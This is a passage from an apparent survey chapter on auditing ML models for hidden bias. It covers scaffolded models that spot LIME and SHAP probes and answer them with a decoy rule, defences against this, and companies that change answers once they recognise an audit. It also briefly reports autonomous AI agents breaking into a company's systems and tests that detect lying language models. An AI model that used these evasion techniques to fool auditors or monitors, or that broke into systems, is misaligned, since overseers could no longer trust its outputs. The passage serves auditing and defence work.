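Any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 separates the scaffolded models from the others for SHAP, but only thresholds from 0.11 to 0.12 do so for LIME. An auditor has to choose the threshold before seeing the results. With LIME, a threshold of 0.10 would have raised a false alarm on COMPAS, and 0.13 would have missed both scaffolded models on Communities and Crime. The models without a detector were also very simple, and a complicated credit model might behave erratically on perturbed inputs even if nobody had manipulated it.

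An auditor can also use these scores to repair an explanation, by discarding the copies with the lowest scores and drawing new ones until there are enough. For LIME on COMPAS with two decoys, this raised the match between the explanation and the features the model actually used from 0.10 to 0.31, the same as for the openly biased model. For SHAP, the match rose only from 0.24 to 0.26, compared with 0.29 for the openly biased model.

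The method needs little data. The scoring worked almost as well with a tenth of the COMPAS records, and the detection result stabilised after about 1,000 perturbed copies. But Carmichael and Scheirer warn that realistic records can be expensive to collect, and that an auditor should limit the rate of queries to avoid making the company suspicious.

They tested only the original kind of scaffolded model, not one that deceives only occasionally. A company that knew about the test could also choose an innocuous rule, perhaps based on postcode, that usually agrees with the biased one, so that few copies would seem out of place. In *Crushing the Evidence*, Kumar and Kasyap (2026) report that the test missed models trained by an informed opponent, though these hid a planted trigger rather than a bias against a group. An auditor with realistic records could also run an outcome test on them, which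 the next section discusses.

### Perturbed inputs that resemble real records

Another defence is to make LIME's artificial records harder for the company's detector to distinguish from real ones. In *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020) replaced LIME's random noise with records from a generative adversarial network, which trains two neural networks against each other. A generator produces artificial records, and a critic tries to tell them from real ones. The critic's task is almost the same as the detector's in a scaffolded model. After training, Saito and colleagues also used the critic to discard the least realistic records.

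Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried several generators with both LIME and SHAP. The most effective one builds a set of decision trees from the data. It creates a record by following a path down a random tree, setting feature values at each branch, and filling in the remaining features from the real records at the end of the path.

Both groups tested defences against an informed opponent who trained the detector on records from the auditor's own generator. The table shows how often the explanation ranked the protected attribute first. The tree generator results are for models with one decoy.

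| Dataset | Method | Ordinary sampling | Realistic sampling, unaware opponent | Realistic sampling, informed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | LIME, neural generator | 0% | 99.9% | 84% |
| | LIME, tree generator | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| | SHAP, tree generator | 43% | 93% | 20% |
| German Credit | LIME, neural generator | 0% | 61% | 29% |
| | LIME, tree generator | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| | SHAP, tree generator | 10% | 28% | 0% |
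| Communities and Crime | LIME, neural generator | 0% | 7% | 6% |
| | LIME, tree generator | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | SHAP, tree generator | 18% | 24% | 0% |

Realistic sampling helped LIME a lot on the first two datasets, even against an informed opponent. It helped little on Communities and Crime, where many of the hundred columns depend on each other. For example, the population shares of different groups must add up to 100%. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that their generators broke such rules, which would make the artificial records easy to detect.

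Requiring the share of white residents to rank first may also be too strict a test for this dataset, because explanations can assign some of its importance to columns that correlate with it. With Saito and colleagues' generator, the share ranked among the top ten features for 83% of communities even against an informed opponent, compared with 9% for ordinary LIME. Without filtering by the critic, the generator's figure was only 11%.

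For SHAP, the defence seems to make things worse against an informed opponent, who hid the protected attribute more often than with ordinary sampling. But this opponent also had to apply the biased rule to fewer real cases. On COMPAS, the detector trained against ordinary SHAP let the biased rule decide 80% of real cases, while the one trained against the tree generator let it decide only 43%. A detector mistakes real people for perturbed inputs more often when those inputs more closely resemble real records.

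The company can choose how likely the detector must rate a record to be real before the biased rule decides the case. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja varied this threshold. The table shows their results for COMPAS with one decoy, when both sides used the tree generator.

| Certainty required | LIME: biased rule decides | LIME: race ranks first | SHAP: biased rule decides | SHAP: race ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
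| 0.3 | 85% | 100% | 62% | 71% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 75% | 43% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 28% | 0% | 36% | 8% |
| 0.7 | 14% | 0% | 31% | 4% |

For LIME at a certainty of 0.5, the test gave 100% in the previous table and 75% when run a second time, so these percentages can vary considerably between runs. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja conclude that enough explanations still revealed the bias to warn a regulator. That is plausible for SHAP, because if 8% of explanations rank race first, an auditor who explains 20 cases has about an 80% chance of seeing at least one of them. The conclusion doesn't hold for LIME at a certainty of 0.6, where race never ranked first.

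At that setting, however, the biased rule decided only 28% of cases. If a random decoy decides the rest and the detector treats both groups alike, the groups' high-risk rates still differ by about 28 percentage points. Realistic sampling therefore limits how much a company can discriminate without LIME detecting it, and an outcome test could find the remaining discrimination.

An auditor can't easily tell in advance which generator will work. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried three, and one of them, based on a neural network, often did worse than the others. Changing the sampling also changed LIME's explanations of ordinary models considerably, but hardly changed SHAP's. Training a generator requires data like the company's, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja recommend a legal requirement to give inspectors access to the training data.

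Carmichael and Scheirer describe three other explanation methods that reduce the effect of scaffolding. NeighborhoodSHAP uses background records similar to the one it explains, and EMaP alters records in directions that better preserve the structure of the data. CLIME needs an expert to write rules about which combinations of values are possible, and works only with discrete values.

### Shapley values conditioned on the data

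*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) points out that SHAP's usual way of treating a feature as absent can combine "never married" with "husband". Conditional Shapley values avoid this by calculating f(S), the score of a partial input, from only the background records that share the person's values for the features in S, rather than from all of them. When S includes marital status, the substitute values for a never-married person come from other never-married people.

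Conditional Shapley values should in theory defeat scaffolding, because they depend only on the model's outputs for realistic records. Two models that agree on all such records get the same attributions, even if they differ on unrealistic ones. In practice the averages are hard to compute, because few real records match a person on many features at once. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, propose two ways to estimate them. The first trains a generative model to fill in the absent features. The second trains a model to predict the explained model's output from a partial record. The second method was more accurate and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations.

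Researchers demonstrated the benefit of conditional Shapley values on the Adult Income data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for any change in output when only the person's sex changed. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people and was equally accurate. Its ordinary Shapley value for sex, averaged over the data, was zero, but its conditional value remained similar to the original network's.

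The zero is correct in one sense, because changing only the sex column no longer affects the output. The conditional value measures how much information a person's sex carries about the score, so it also reflects proxies in other columns. That may be what a regulator concerned about proxies wants to know. But a model that uses only legitimate features can also get a non-zero conditional value for sex if those features correlate with sex.

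### Credit for features the model ignores

To see how large this effect can be, suppose a bank's score is the applicant's income, measured in standard deviations from the average. The data also include the applicant's rent, which the model ignores but which has a correlation of 0.85 with income. One applicant has an income of 0.5 and a rent of 1.5 on this scale. If only the rent is known, the expected score is 0.85 × 1.5 = 1.275.

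| Order of arrival | Credit to income | Credit to rent |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | +0.50 | 0 |
| Rent first | 0.50 − 1.275 = −0.775 | +1.275 |
| Average (conditional Shapley value) | −0.14 | +0.64 |

The model uses only income, yet rent gets the largest attribution and income appears to count against the applicant. Ordinary Shapley values would give income +0.50 and rent 0.

If both features follow a normal distribution, the ignored feature ranks first for 32% of applicants (arcsin(0.85)/π). Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) simulated the same set-up in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, and the ignored feature ranked first in more than 30% of 500 cases.

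They also showed that a company could exploit this. They built scaffolded models for the COMPAS and Communities and Crime datasets, using two decoy features that correlated with race. Conditional Shapley values ranked a decoy first more often than race, so they failed to expose the bias, as did ordinary SHAP.

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise, ManifoldShap, which draws substitute values in the ordinary way but averages only over the resulting records that a filter classifies as realistic. In their simulation, it ranked the ignored feature first in 4% of cases. When they altered the model's behaviour outside a region containing 99.9% of the data, this share rose to about 10%, compared with more than 50% for ordinary Shapley values. On the scaffolded models, ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked a decoy first.

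The test on scaffolded models favoured the defence, however, because the models switched rules at the same boundary that the filter used to separate realistic records from unrealistic ones. A real auditor would have to train a filter without seeing the company's detector. If the two disagreed on any records, the innocuous rule could influence the explanation again.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* still recommends keeping queries close to the data to counter scaffolding. The trials suggest that this makes deception harder, but an auditor would also have to accept that some credit goes to the wrong features. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a study with human reviewers, conditional Shapley values significantly increased analysts' confidence without improving their accuracy.

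### What realistic infills might do for text

For text, the closest equivalent is infilling, in which a language model replaces the removed words. A detector that relies on broken grammar would find little to detect in an infilled sentence such as "the film is really good". Judging by the results on tables, infilling would probably help against a company unaware of the defence, but less against one that trained its detector on infills from the same language model.

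Misplaced credit would probably carry over as well. Suppose a classifier penalises reference letters that contain "Ms" and ignores every other word. If letters about women use the word "caring" more often, its presence makes "Ms" a more likely infill and lowers the average score. A conditional Shapley value would then assign part of the penalty to "caring". The attribution would correctly hint at a gender bias, but removing "caring" from the letters would not fix it.

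### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

Chauhan and colleagues tried to combine LIME's resistance to poor detectors with SHAP's more gradual failure against good ones. Their method, SHLIME, multiplies each feature's LIME attribution by its SHAP attribution.

On COMPAS, SHLIME's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that SHLIME is more reliable than LIME or SHAP alone. Their evidence is weak because they used a single dataset and detectors trained to recognise either LIME's inputs or SHAP's. They acknowledge that a fair comparison would require a detector built for SHLIME, and they did not test how well SHLIME explains ordinary models.

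Multiplying LIME's and SHAP's attributions is also an odd way to combine them. If a model hides its use of race so well that LIME gives race an attribution of zero, the product is zero whatever SHAP's attribution is. Two negative attributions, such as −0.4 and −0.3, give a positive product of 0.12. Chauhan and colleagues describe SHAP values as lying between 0 and 1 and use them to scale LIME's, but Shapley values can be negative, as the −0.45 for "not" in the first section shows. Running both methods and comparing the two lists of attributions would keep all the information.

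### Proving that the company computed the explanation as stated

A bank's customer can't normally check whether an explanation describes the model that made the decision. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) address this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it, in this case the model's weights.

Before it receives any applications, the bank publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model. This is a short string that reveals nothing about the weights but prevents the bank from substituting different ones later. The bank also commits to a random number. LIME's settings, such as the bandwidth, are either public or part of the commitment. Each application then proceeds as follows:

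1. The customer sends the application and another random number.
2. The sum of the two random numbers determines the perturbed inputs through a fixed formula, so neither side can choose them.
3. The bank returns the decision, the LIME explanation and a proof.
4. The customer's software checks the proof.

The proof shows that the perturbed inputs came from the agreed random numbers, that the committed model scored them and that the surrogate model fits those scores as well as it should. The software doesn't have to repeat the fitting, because for this type of regression the bank can supply numbers that give a lower limit on the error of any surrogate. If the error of the bank's surrogate is close to that limit, no other surrogate can be much better.

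Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three tabular datasets with 14 to 23 features, using 300 perturbed inputs per explanation. For neural networks with standard LIME, creating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors. Checking the proof took at most 0.12 seconds, and its size was at most about 13 kilobytes.

They also tried a variant called BorderLIME, which first searches for a nearby point where the decision changes and explains the model there. This helps with applicants far from the borderline, whose perturbed copies might all get the same decision. Creating a proof for BorderLIME took 4.85 minutes.

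The tested models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees. Each perturbed input requires a proof that the model scored it correctly, so the computation grows with the size of the model and the number of samples. If the time grew in proportion to the number of samples, LIME's default of 5,000 would take about 25 minutes even for these networks. Yadav and colleagues did not test text classifiers, and language models are many orders of magnitude larger than the models they tested.

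Unlike the other defences, this one has a mathematical guarantee that holds even against a company that knows the whole procedure. Such a company has a negligible chance of producing a valid proof for a false calculation, but the guarantee covers only the calculation.

| Deception | Does the proof prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Explaining a fairer surrogate instead of the real model | Yes |
| Inventing a harmless rule for each applicant | Yes |
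| Trying many seeds and keeping the most flattering result | Yes |
| Changing LIME's settings from one applicant to the next | Yes |
| Choosing flattering settings before making the commitment | No |
| Committing to a scaffolded model | No |

ExpProof does not cover SHAP. A similar system for SHAP could make a company commit to its background data. This would stop the company from changing the data later, but it would not show that the company had chosen the data fairly.

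ExpProof's most serious gap is that it does not protect against scaffolded models. A bank that commits to one can follow every step honestly and supply a valid proof, but the explanation will still describe the innocuous rule. ExpProof assumes that the type of model is public, which might expose a crude combination of two rules and a detector, but the bank could probably train a single neural network to imitate all three parts.

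Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot prevent this kind of manipulation. They suggest adding a cryptographic proof of how the company trained the model, which could show that the company followed a stated procedure. Someone would still have to check that the procedure and the data were acceptable.

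## What an auditor can learn from queries alone

An auditor with black-box access can run an explanation method on altered records, or an outcome test, which compares the model's decisions on real records across groups. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. The outcome test is a simple count of decisions, but it can protect people from a scaffolded model, which a proof that LIME ran correctly can't do.

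### Two hundred real records

Suppose a court uses a scaffolded model that labels every African-American defendant, and no one else, high-risk. An auditor runs LIME on one defendant, and LIME queries the model with 5,000 perturbed records. The model's detector identifies these records as perturbed, and the model applies the innocuous rule to them. LIME therefore attributes the prediction to a decoy feature and gives race an attribution near zero.

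The auditor then submits the unaltered records of 100 African-American defendants and 100 others. The model labels all of the African-American defendants high-risk and none of the others. These 200 queries are far fewer than LIME used for a single defendant.

The outcome test works because it uses real records, which contain nothing to distinguish them from the court's other cases. A company that wanted these 200 decisions to look fair would therefore have to treat similar defendants fairly too, unless it could recognise the auditor's queries in some other way.

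Milder discrimination takes more records to detect. If a bank approves 50% of men and 40% of women, a test with 100 of each has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so it could easily miss the 10-point gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs nearly 400 records per group.

An outcome test also doesn't show what causes a gap, as in the earlier example of the employer hiring people to carry heavy objects. Querying pairs of records that differ only in the protected attribute shows whether the attribute itself changes the output. These pairs miss the effects of proxies like postcode, which an outcome test can reveal, so it makes sense to run both.

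Text makes both tests harder, because a reference letter has no column for sex. The auditor has to know whom each letter describes, or create pairs by changing "Ms Jones" to "Mr Jones" and all the pronouns to match. An edited letter is still ordinary English, so a detector trained on the broken sentences LIME generates would probably not flag it.

### Who has to prove what

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a statistical test in which the starting hypothesis serves as a legal presumption. The choice of presumption matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose a regulator tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points, and a test on 100 men and 100 women finds approval rates of 50% and 42%. The measured gap is 8 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to 22, so the true gap could be within the limit or above it.

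The evidence is too weak to overturn either presumption, so the bank passes if the auditor presumes that it complies and fails if the auditor presumes that it doesn't. Cen and Alur point out that a presumption of compliance gives a company a reason to hand over as little data as possible, while the opposite presumption gives it a reason to provide more.

Either way, the auditor has to make assumptions about where the records came from. If different people apply next year, a gap among last year's applicants is weak evidence of the gap among next year's.

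### Explanations in a dispute

An outcome test is simple enough that an auditor may not need explanations at all. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue this in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* for disputes such as a rejected loan application, where the bank explains its own decision and the applicant may want to challenge it. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the background data and even the model, and each choice can change the explanation. Nobody can show which reasonable choice is correct, so the bank can pick whichever suits it.

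Bordt and colleagues illustrate this with several experiments:

- They explained one person's prediction in the Adult Income data with four attribution methods. SHAP gave the first of the 12 features a large attribution, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth feature highest.
- On a diabetes dataset, linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions. SHAP still explained the two models differently for a patient about whom they agreed.
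- On breast-cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.
- In the German Credit data, each person had more than 100 counterfactual explanations. For a typical person, fewer than half of those that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision.

Most of these examples are individual cases, so they show that explanations can diverge but not how often they do. The methods in the Adult Income example also measure different things. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that it is what gives the bank its freedom. A regulator could limit that freedom by prescribing the method, settings and background data in advance. But the bank could still choose among equally accurate models, and a regulator would find it hard to say that a random forest was the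 wrong choice.

Their second argument is that an examiner who can check the bank's explanations doesn't need them. The examiner has to query the real model to find out whether the explanations reflect it, and an examiner who can query the model can test it for discrimination directly. Bordt and colleagues don't claim that queries can settle every legal question. They also think reading the source code would not solve the problem, because it could expose a manipulated explanation but not identify the correct one.

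The argument is weaker against explanations that the auditor produces. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods, and say the important difference is who designs and runs them. An auditor who has no idea what to test could run LIME to look for suspicious features, which would be useful leads to check with direct queries. If LIME listed none, that would not prove that the model uses none.

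Explanations are still useful when everyone involved wants the same thing. Bordt and colleagues give debugging and scientific research as examples. The developer of the newsgroup classifier in the first section would want to know that it relied on "Posting", and would have no reason to choose settings that hid this.

### Levels of access

Even the best tests only sample a model's behaviour. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than queries. They distinguish four main levels of access.

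| Level | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Outcome tests, paired queries, LIME and SHAP |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as a few activations | More efficient searches for failures |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further | Stronger searches for failures, study of internal mechanisms, tests for hidden abilities |
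| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, internal test results | Tracing problems to their source, better-targeted tests |

Their main objection to black-box audits is that a model has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. Queries also test the whole system at once, so if a filter blocks offensive answers before they reach the auditor, the auditor can't tell whether the model underneath has improved. A company that knows the tests can also correct the answers to those tests without fixing the underlying problem.

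An auditor with more than query access might find a scaffolded model's detector in the source code. If the company had merged the scaffold's parts into a single neural network, the training data would probably still contain thousands of strange records labelled by a different rule. Documentation might show why they were created.

Examining a model's internals can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent, which is hard to get from queries. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a language model panders to users' politics. Queries can only produce examples of the model pandering or not pandering. If no classifier could work out a user's politics from the model's internal activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model can't adapt its answers to them. A classifier that succeeded wouldn't show that the model panders, because a model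 may represent a user's politics without using them. Casper and colleagues also describe methods for studying internals as imperfect and still under development.

Companies object that this kind of access could leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or inviting them to work in secure rooms on the company's premises. They compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear facilities.

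Cen and Alur ask what minimum access an auditor needs. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture and the finished model. An auditor can find bad practice by examining any of the first three. For instance, Facebook's ranking system once gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which spread emotional content, and an early look at the training procedure might have prompted questions about that weighting. But the same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently, so only the finished model provides direct evidence of how the system behaves. Querying it is the least intrusive way to get that evidence. An auditor can also use the same queries on different kinds of model, and can run them before the system affects anyone.

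Cen and Alur agree with Casper and colleagues that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions and aren't sufficient in every case. They disagree about how much more access to ask for, because Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need full access to the development process.

In practice, an auditor may not even be able to query the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the only outside investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers worked in OpenAI's offices for six days and could not query the main model involved.

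### When the company recognises the audit

Cen and Alur also write that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This is true only if the company answers the auditor as it answers everyone else. They list protection against manipulation as an open problem, and research on it shows that the guarantee can fail in at least two ways.

If the company supplies the records, it can hand-pick a sample that looks fair. In a US census dataset on income, Lafargue and colleagues found a true ratio of 0.67 between the groups' rates of favourable outcomes. Undetected samples reached 0.95 when they contained a tenth of the records and 0.84 when they contained a fifth, both above the common threshold of 0.8. In a dataset on public health coverage, the true ratio was 0.32, and the best undetected sample reached only 0.35. A failure can therefore be easier to hide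 when the true ratio is closer to the threshold, but other factors matter too. In the bank-account fraud data, the true ratio was 0.35, yet undetected samples still reached the threshold because so few cases are positive that small changes were enough.

Even when the auditor supplies the records, the company can change its answers if it recognises them. It doesn't need a detector, because regulators often announce an audit in advance and may use a known account. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public Ad Library. It then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found, so the platform looked cleaner to the regulators than to its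 users.

Very few changed answers may be enough. In an audit of 200 men and 200 women, changing one decision moves a group's approval rate by half a percentage point. A bank whose gap is one point above the limit can pass by changing two answers out of 400. In general, the minimum is

(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

The scaffolded model in the first example would have to give many more false answers, 80 if each group has 100 defendants and the permitted gap is 20 points. But if the company recognises the whole batch, giving 80 false answers is no harder than giving two.

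One remedy is not to announce the audit. Cen and Alur mention "sock puppet" audits, in which a program poses as ordinary users of a platform. This is easier with a social network than with a bank, which checks its customers' identities.

### What the auditor knows in advance

An auditor may notice that the answers look wrong even when the company knows who is asking. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) analyses this as a game. When the auditor sends a batch of records, the company recognises all of them and may give different answers from the model it uses for its customers. The auditor checks whether the answers are fair, meaning that both groups get favourable decisions at the same rate, and believable, meaning that a sensible model for this task could have produced them.

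Their first theorem is that the audit can always fail if the company knows which answers the auditor would believe, because the company can pick answers that are both fair and believable. The proof assumes that such answers exist, since otherwise the auditor could condemn the company before sending a query. It also assumes that the company's honest answers would be believable, since otherwise the auditor would accuse honest companies. A public dataset is therefore a poor basis for judging whether answers are believable, because the company can use it too.

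The auditor does better with a private set of records whose correct answers are known. Suppose 70% of the men and 50% of the women in this set repaid their loans. A bank that equalises its approval rates only for the audit must misclassify some of these people, and the auditor may detect the change from the extra errors. If men and women repaid at the same rate, however, equal approval rates would not reduce the bank's accuracy, and the auditor could not detect the change.

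Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' second theorem gives the chance of detection. It depends on the number of queries and on the ratio δ/τ, where δ is the distance from the correct answers to the nearest set of perfectly fair answers, and τ is the largest distance from the correct answers that the auditor will accept. The theorem assumes that

- the company's honest answers lie within τ of the correct ones,
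- every set of answers within τ is equally likely, and
- the company changes its answers as little as possible to make them perfectly fair.

With 100 queries, the chance of detection is about 20% if δ is a tenth of τ, 75% if it is a fifth and 97% if it is three tenths. (The printed formula gives probabilities above 1 for such values, apparently because of a sign error, so these figures come from the geometry behind it.)

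The second assumption probably overstates how often the auditor would catch cheating. With 100 queries, the answers form a point in a space of 100 dimensions, and nearly all the volume of a ball there lies close to its surface. If all points are equally likely, then an honest company almost always just barely passes, so even a small change is likely to push it over the limit. A company with a more accurate model would have more room to cheat.

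The experiments were less encouraging than the theorem. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested models on census records, to predict whether people in Minnesota had a job, and on photographs of celebrities. They manipulated the answers by adapting four standard techniques for making models fairer and applying them only to the auditor's records. The company could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then based the auditor's error limit on the accuracy of the best model they could train, and increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000. When the task was to recognise whether a celebrity was smiling, the gap that the company could hide shrank to zero. In the other three settings, the company could still hide some of the gap however many queries the auditor used.

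Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models make similar numbers of errors and the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. Decisions about credit or bail are much harder to predict, so false answers are easier to pass off as ordinary mistakes.

### Hiding the audit among other records

Godinot and colleagues propose a way to stop the company from knowing which answers the auditor checks. The auditor and the company first agree on a large set of records, say 2,000. The company computes its decisions on all of them and commits to those decisions cryptographically, as in ExpProof. The auditor then looks up 400 of the decisions using private information retrieval, a technique that lets someone read entries from a database without revealing which ones. The lookups take about a tenth of a second for a one-gigabyte database, and the company doesn't have to alter its model.

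The auditor also needs some "canaries", which are records whose genuine decisions are already known, perhaps because the auditor obtained them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the company changes the answer to a canary, the auditor has caught it. With k canaries, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − q × share of answers changed)^k

where q is the chance that the company fails to recognise a canary.

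The main theorem gives a number of changed answers that is enough for the company to pass with a chosen probability. It assumes that the auditor picks the 400 records at random and that the company can change any answer. Because the company doesn't know which records the auditor will pick, it has to leave a safety margin for an unlucky draw. The theorem doesn't prove that the company needs this many changes, and a company willing to take more risk could make fewer. The table compares several strategies for a company with a gap of 26 points and a limit of 25, assuming equal groups, five canaries and q = 0.8. The third and fourth rows come from a standard approximation for random samples, not from the theorem.

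| Audit and strategy | Answers changed | Share changed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company knows the 400 records | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Hidden records, theorem's number for a 95% chance of passing | 220 of 2,000 | 11% | 37% |
| Hidden records, approximate number for a 95% chance | 80 of 2,000 | 4% | 15% |
| Hidden records, about an even chance of passing | 10 of 2,000 | 0.5% | 2% |

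Hiding the records therefore helps most against a company that wants to be sure of passing. A company willing to risk failing still changes the same small share of its answers, but it now fails the audit about half the time.

Godinot and colleagues also calculated detection rates for a company that wants to hide half of its gap, in seven settings across three datasets. For race in the COMPAS data, hiding the records raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90% with 50 canaries. The third dataset consists of social media posts from a study of hate speech, with language as the protected attribute. Few other tests in this field use text. For these posts, the chance of detection rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%, because the gap was tiny and the smaller group made up 8% of the posts.

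These rates are calculated from the formulas, not measured in simulated attacks. In all seven settings the permitted gap was too small for the theorem's safety margin, so the calculation assumes that the company erases its whole gap instead of half of it. This doubles the share of changed answers, and so roughly doubles the chance of detection when that chance is low.

Godinot and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of the protocol. The company knows the 2,000 records, so it can treat all of them more fairly than it treats its customers. Only canaries, or a comparison with decisions that customers have received, could reveal this.

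### A different model after the audit

A company could also answer every query honestly and then change its model the next day. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much damage this could do. In their set-up, the auditor records the model's decisions on some of the people in a dataset. The company may then switch to any model that makes the same decisions about those people.

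Suppose the dataset contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the model approves 600 of the men and 500 of the women. To widen the gap as far as possible, the company would approve the 400 rejected men and reject the 500 approved women, which means changing 900 decisions. Each decision that the auditor has recorded is one the company can't change. The gap can therefore grow by at least

(changeable decisions − audited decisions) / size of the larger group

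With 200 audited decisions, this is (900 − 200)/1,000 = 0.7, so the gap could rise from 10 to at least 80 points, even if the auditor knows which 200 decisions to check.

The theorem assumes that the company knows which records the auditor checked and can build a model that makes any combination of decisions. Real models are less flexible, and when Verma and colleagues tried the switch with logistic regression and neural networks, the gap grew less than the formula allows. If the auditor must also choose records whose gap is close to that of the whole dataset, a second theorem allows a still larger gap, because the auditor can no longer concentrate on the decisions the company would most want to change.

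Verma and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that, for sufficiently flexible models, no strategy for choosing queries protects against such a switch better than picking records at random. But these results apply to a single audit that certifies a model permanently. Testing 100 new men and 100 new women after the switch would clearly reveal a gap of 80 points. Repeated audits with fresh records are therefore a good defence, as long as the company can't recognise the audit queries.

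### How much access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured how much different resources help an auditor. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied the number of queries, the size of the network and the access to the audited model.

The first task was to estimate the gap between two groups. The audited models were 1,650 small classifiers trained on artificial data with five features. For the larger auditing networks, increasing the number of queries from 4 to up to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the models' internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

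The second task was to detect false answers. The company sometimes returned the model's response to a different record, chosen so that the decision changed but the model's confidence looked normal. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by the chance that it rated a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. An auditor that saw only decisions scored about 0.5, no matter how many queries it made. On average, access to the raw score behind each decision added 0.08, the network layer closest to the output added 0.06, and the layer closest to the input added another 0.05. The early layer probably helps because it keeps more information about the record that the model actually processed.

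This is consistent with Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' finding that an auditor can sometimes detect false answers from decisions alone, because their auditor knew the correct answers for some records and Goyal and colleagues' auditor did not. Private knowledge can therefore partly replace access to internals. Goyal and colleagues' experiment assumes that the company doesn't fake the internals, though they expect faking them to be harder than faking a decision.

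The third task was to detect lies by four language models. With 3,000 examples but only the text of the replies and the probabilities of their words, the auditor scored 0.90. With access to one internal layer, it scored 0.92 from just 100 examples and 0.98 from 3,000. But it did much worse on kinds of lies it had not trained on. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lies more access made the results worse.

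All these scores are minimums, since a better auditing method might score higher with the same resources. The small artificial classifiers are also very different from a real credit model. Still, the results suggest that an auditor who trusts the company's answers should ask for more records, and one who doesn't should ask for access to the model's internals.

### Which check catches which deception

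The table compares five checks. In the "Hidden queries" column, the auditor poses as ordinary customers or uses private retrieval with canaries. In the other columns, the company may know that an audit is under way. The outcome test uses real records the auditor chose, and a "yes" for it assumes there are enough of them. Most of the evidence comes from tabular data, so the entries are more tentative for text.

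| Deception | Auditor's own LIME or SHAP | Outcome test | Pairs differing only in the protected attribute | Hidden queries | Code, training data and internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded model | Unreliable | Yes | Usually | Not needed | Usually |
| Hand-picked background data | Yes, with randomly drawn data | Shows the gap but not its cause | Yes | Not needed | Yes, with the full records |
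| Fairer surrogate or invented rule given as the explanation | Usually | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Hand-picked records for the outcome test | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes, with the full records |
| Proxy such as postcode in place of race | May show the proxy | Yes | No | Not needed | Sometimes |
| False answers during the audit | No | Only if they look implausible | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
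| Different model after the audit | No | Only if repeated | Only if repeated | Yes, if repeated | Only if repeated |

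## Studies of the people who use explanations

A misleading explanation does less harm if readers notice the problem. To study whether they do, some researchers ask people how much they trust a model after seeing an explanation of it. Others set a task with a known answer, such as finding an error in the data, and count how often people get it right. The two methods can lead to very different conclusions because people are often more confident than their results justify.

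### How data scientists choose between explanations

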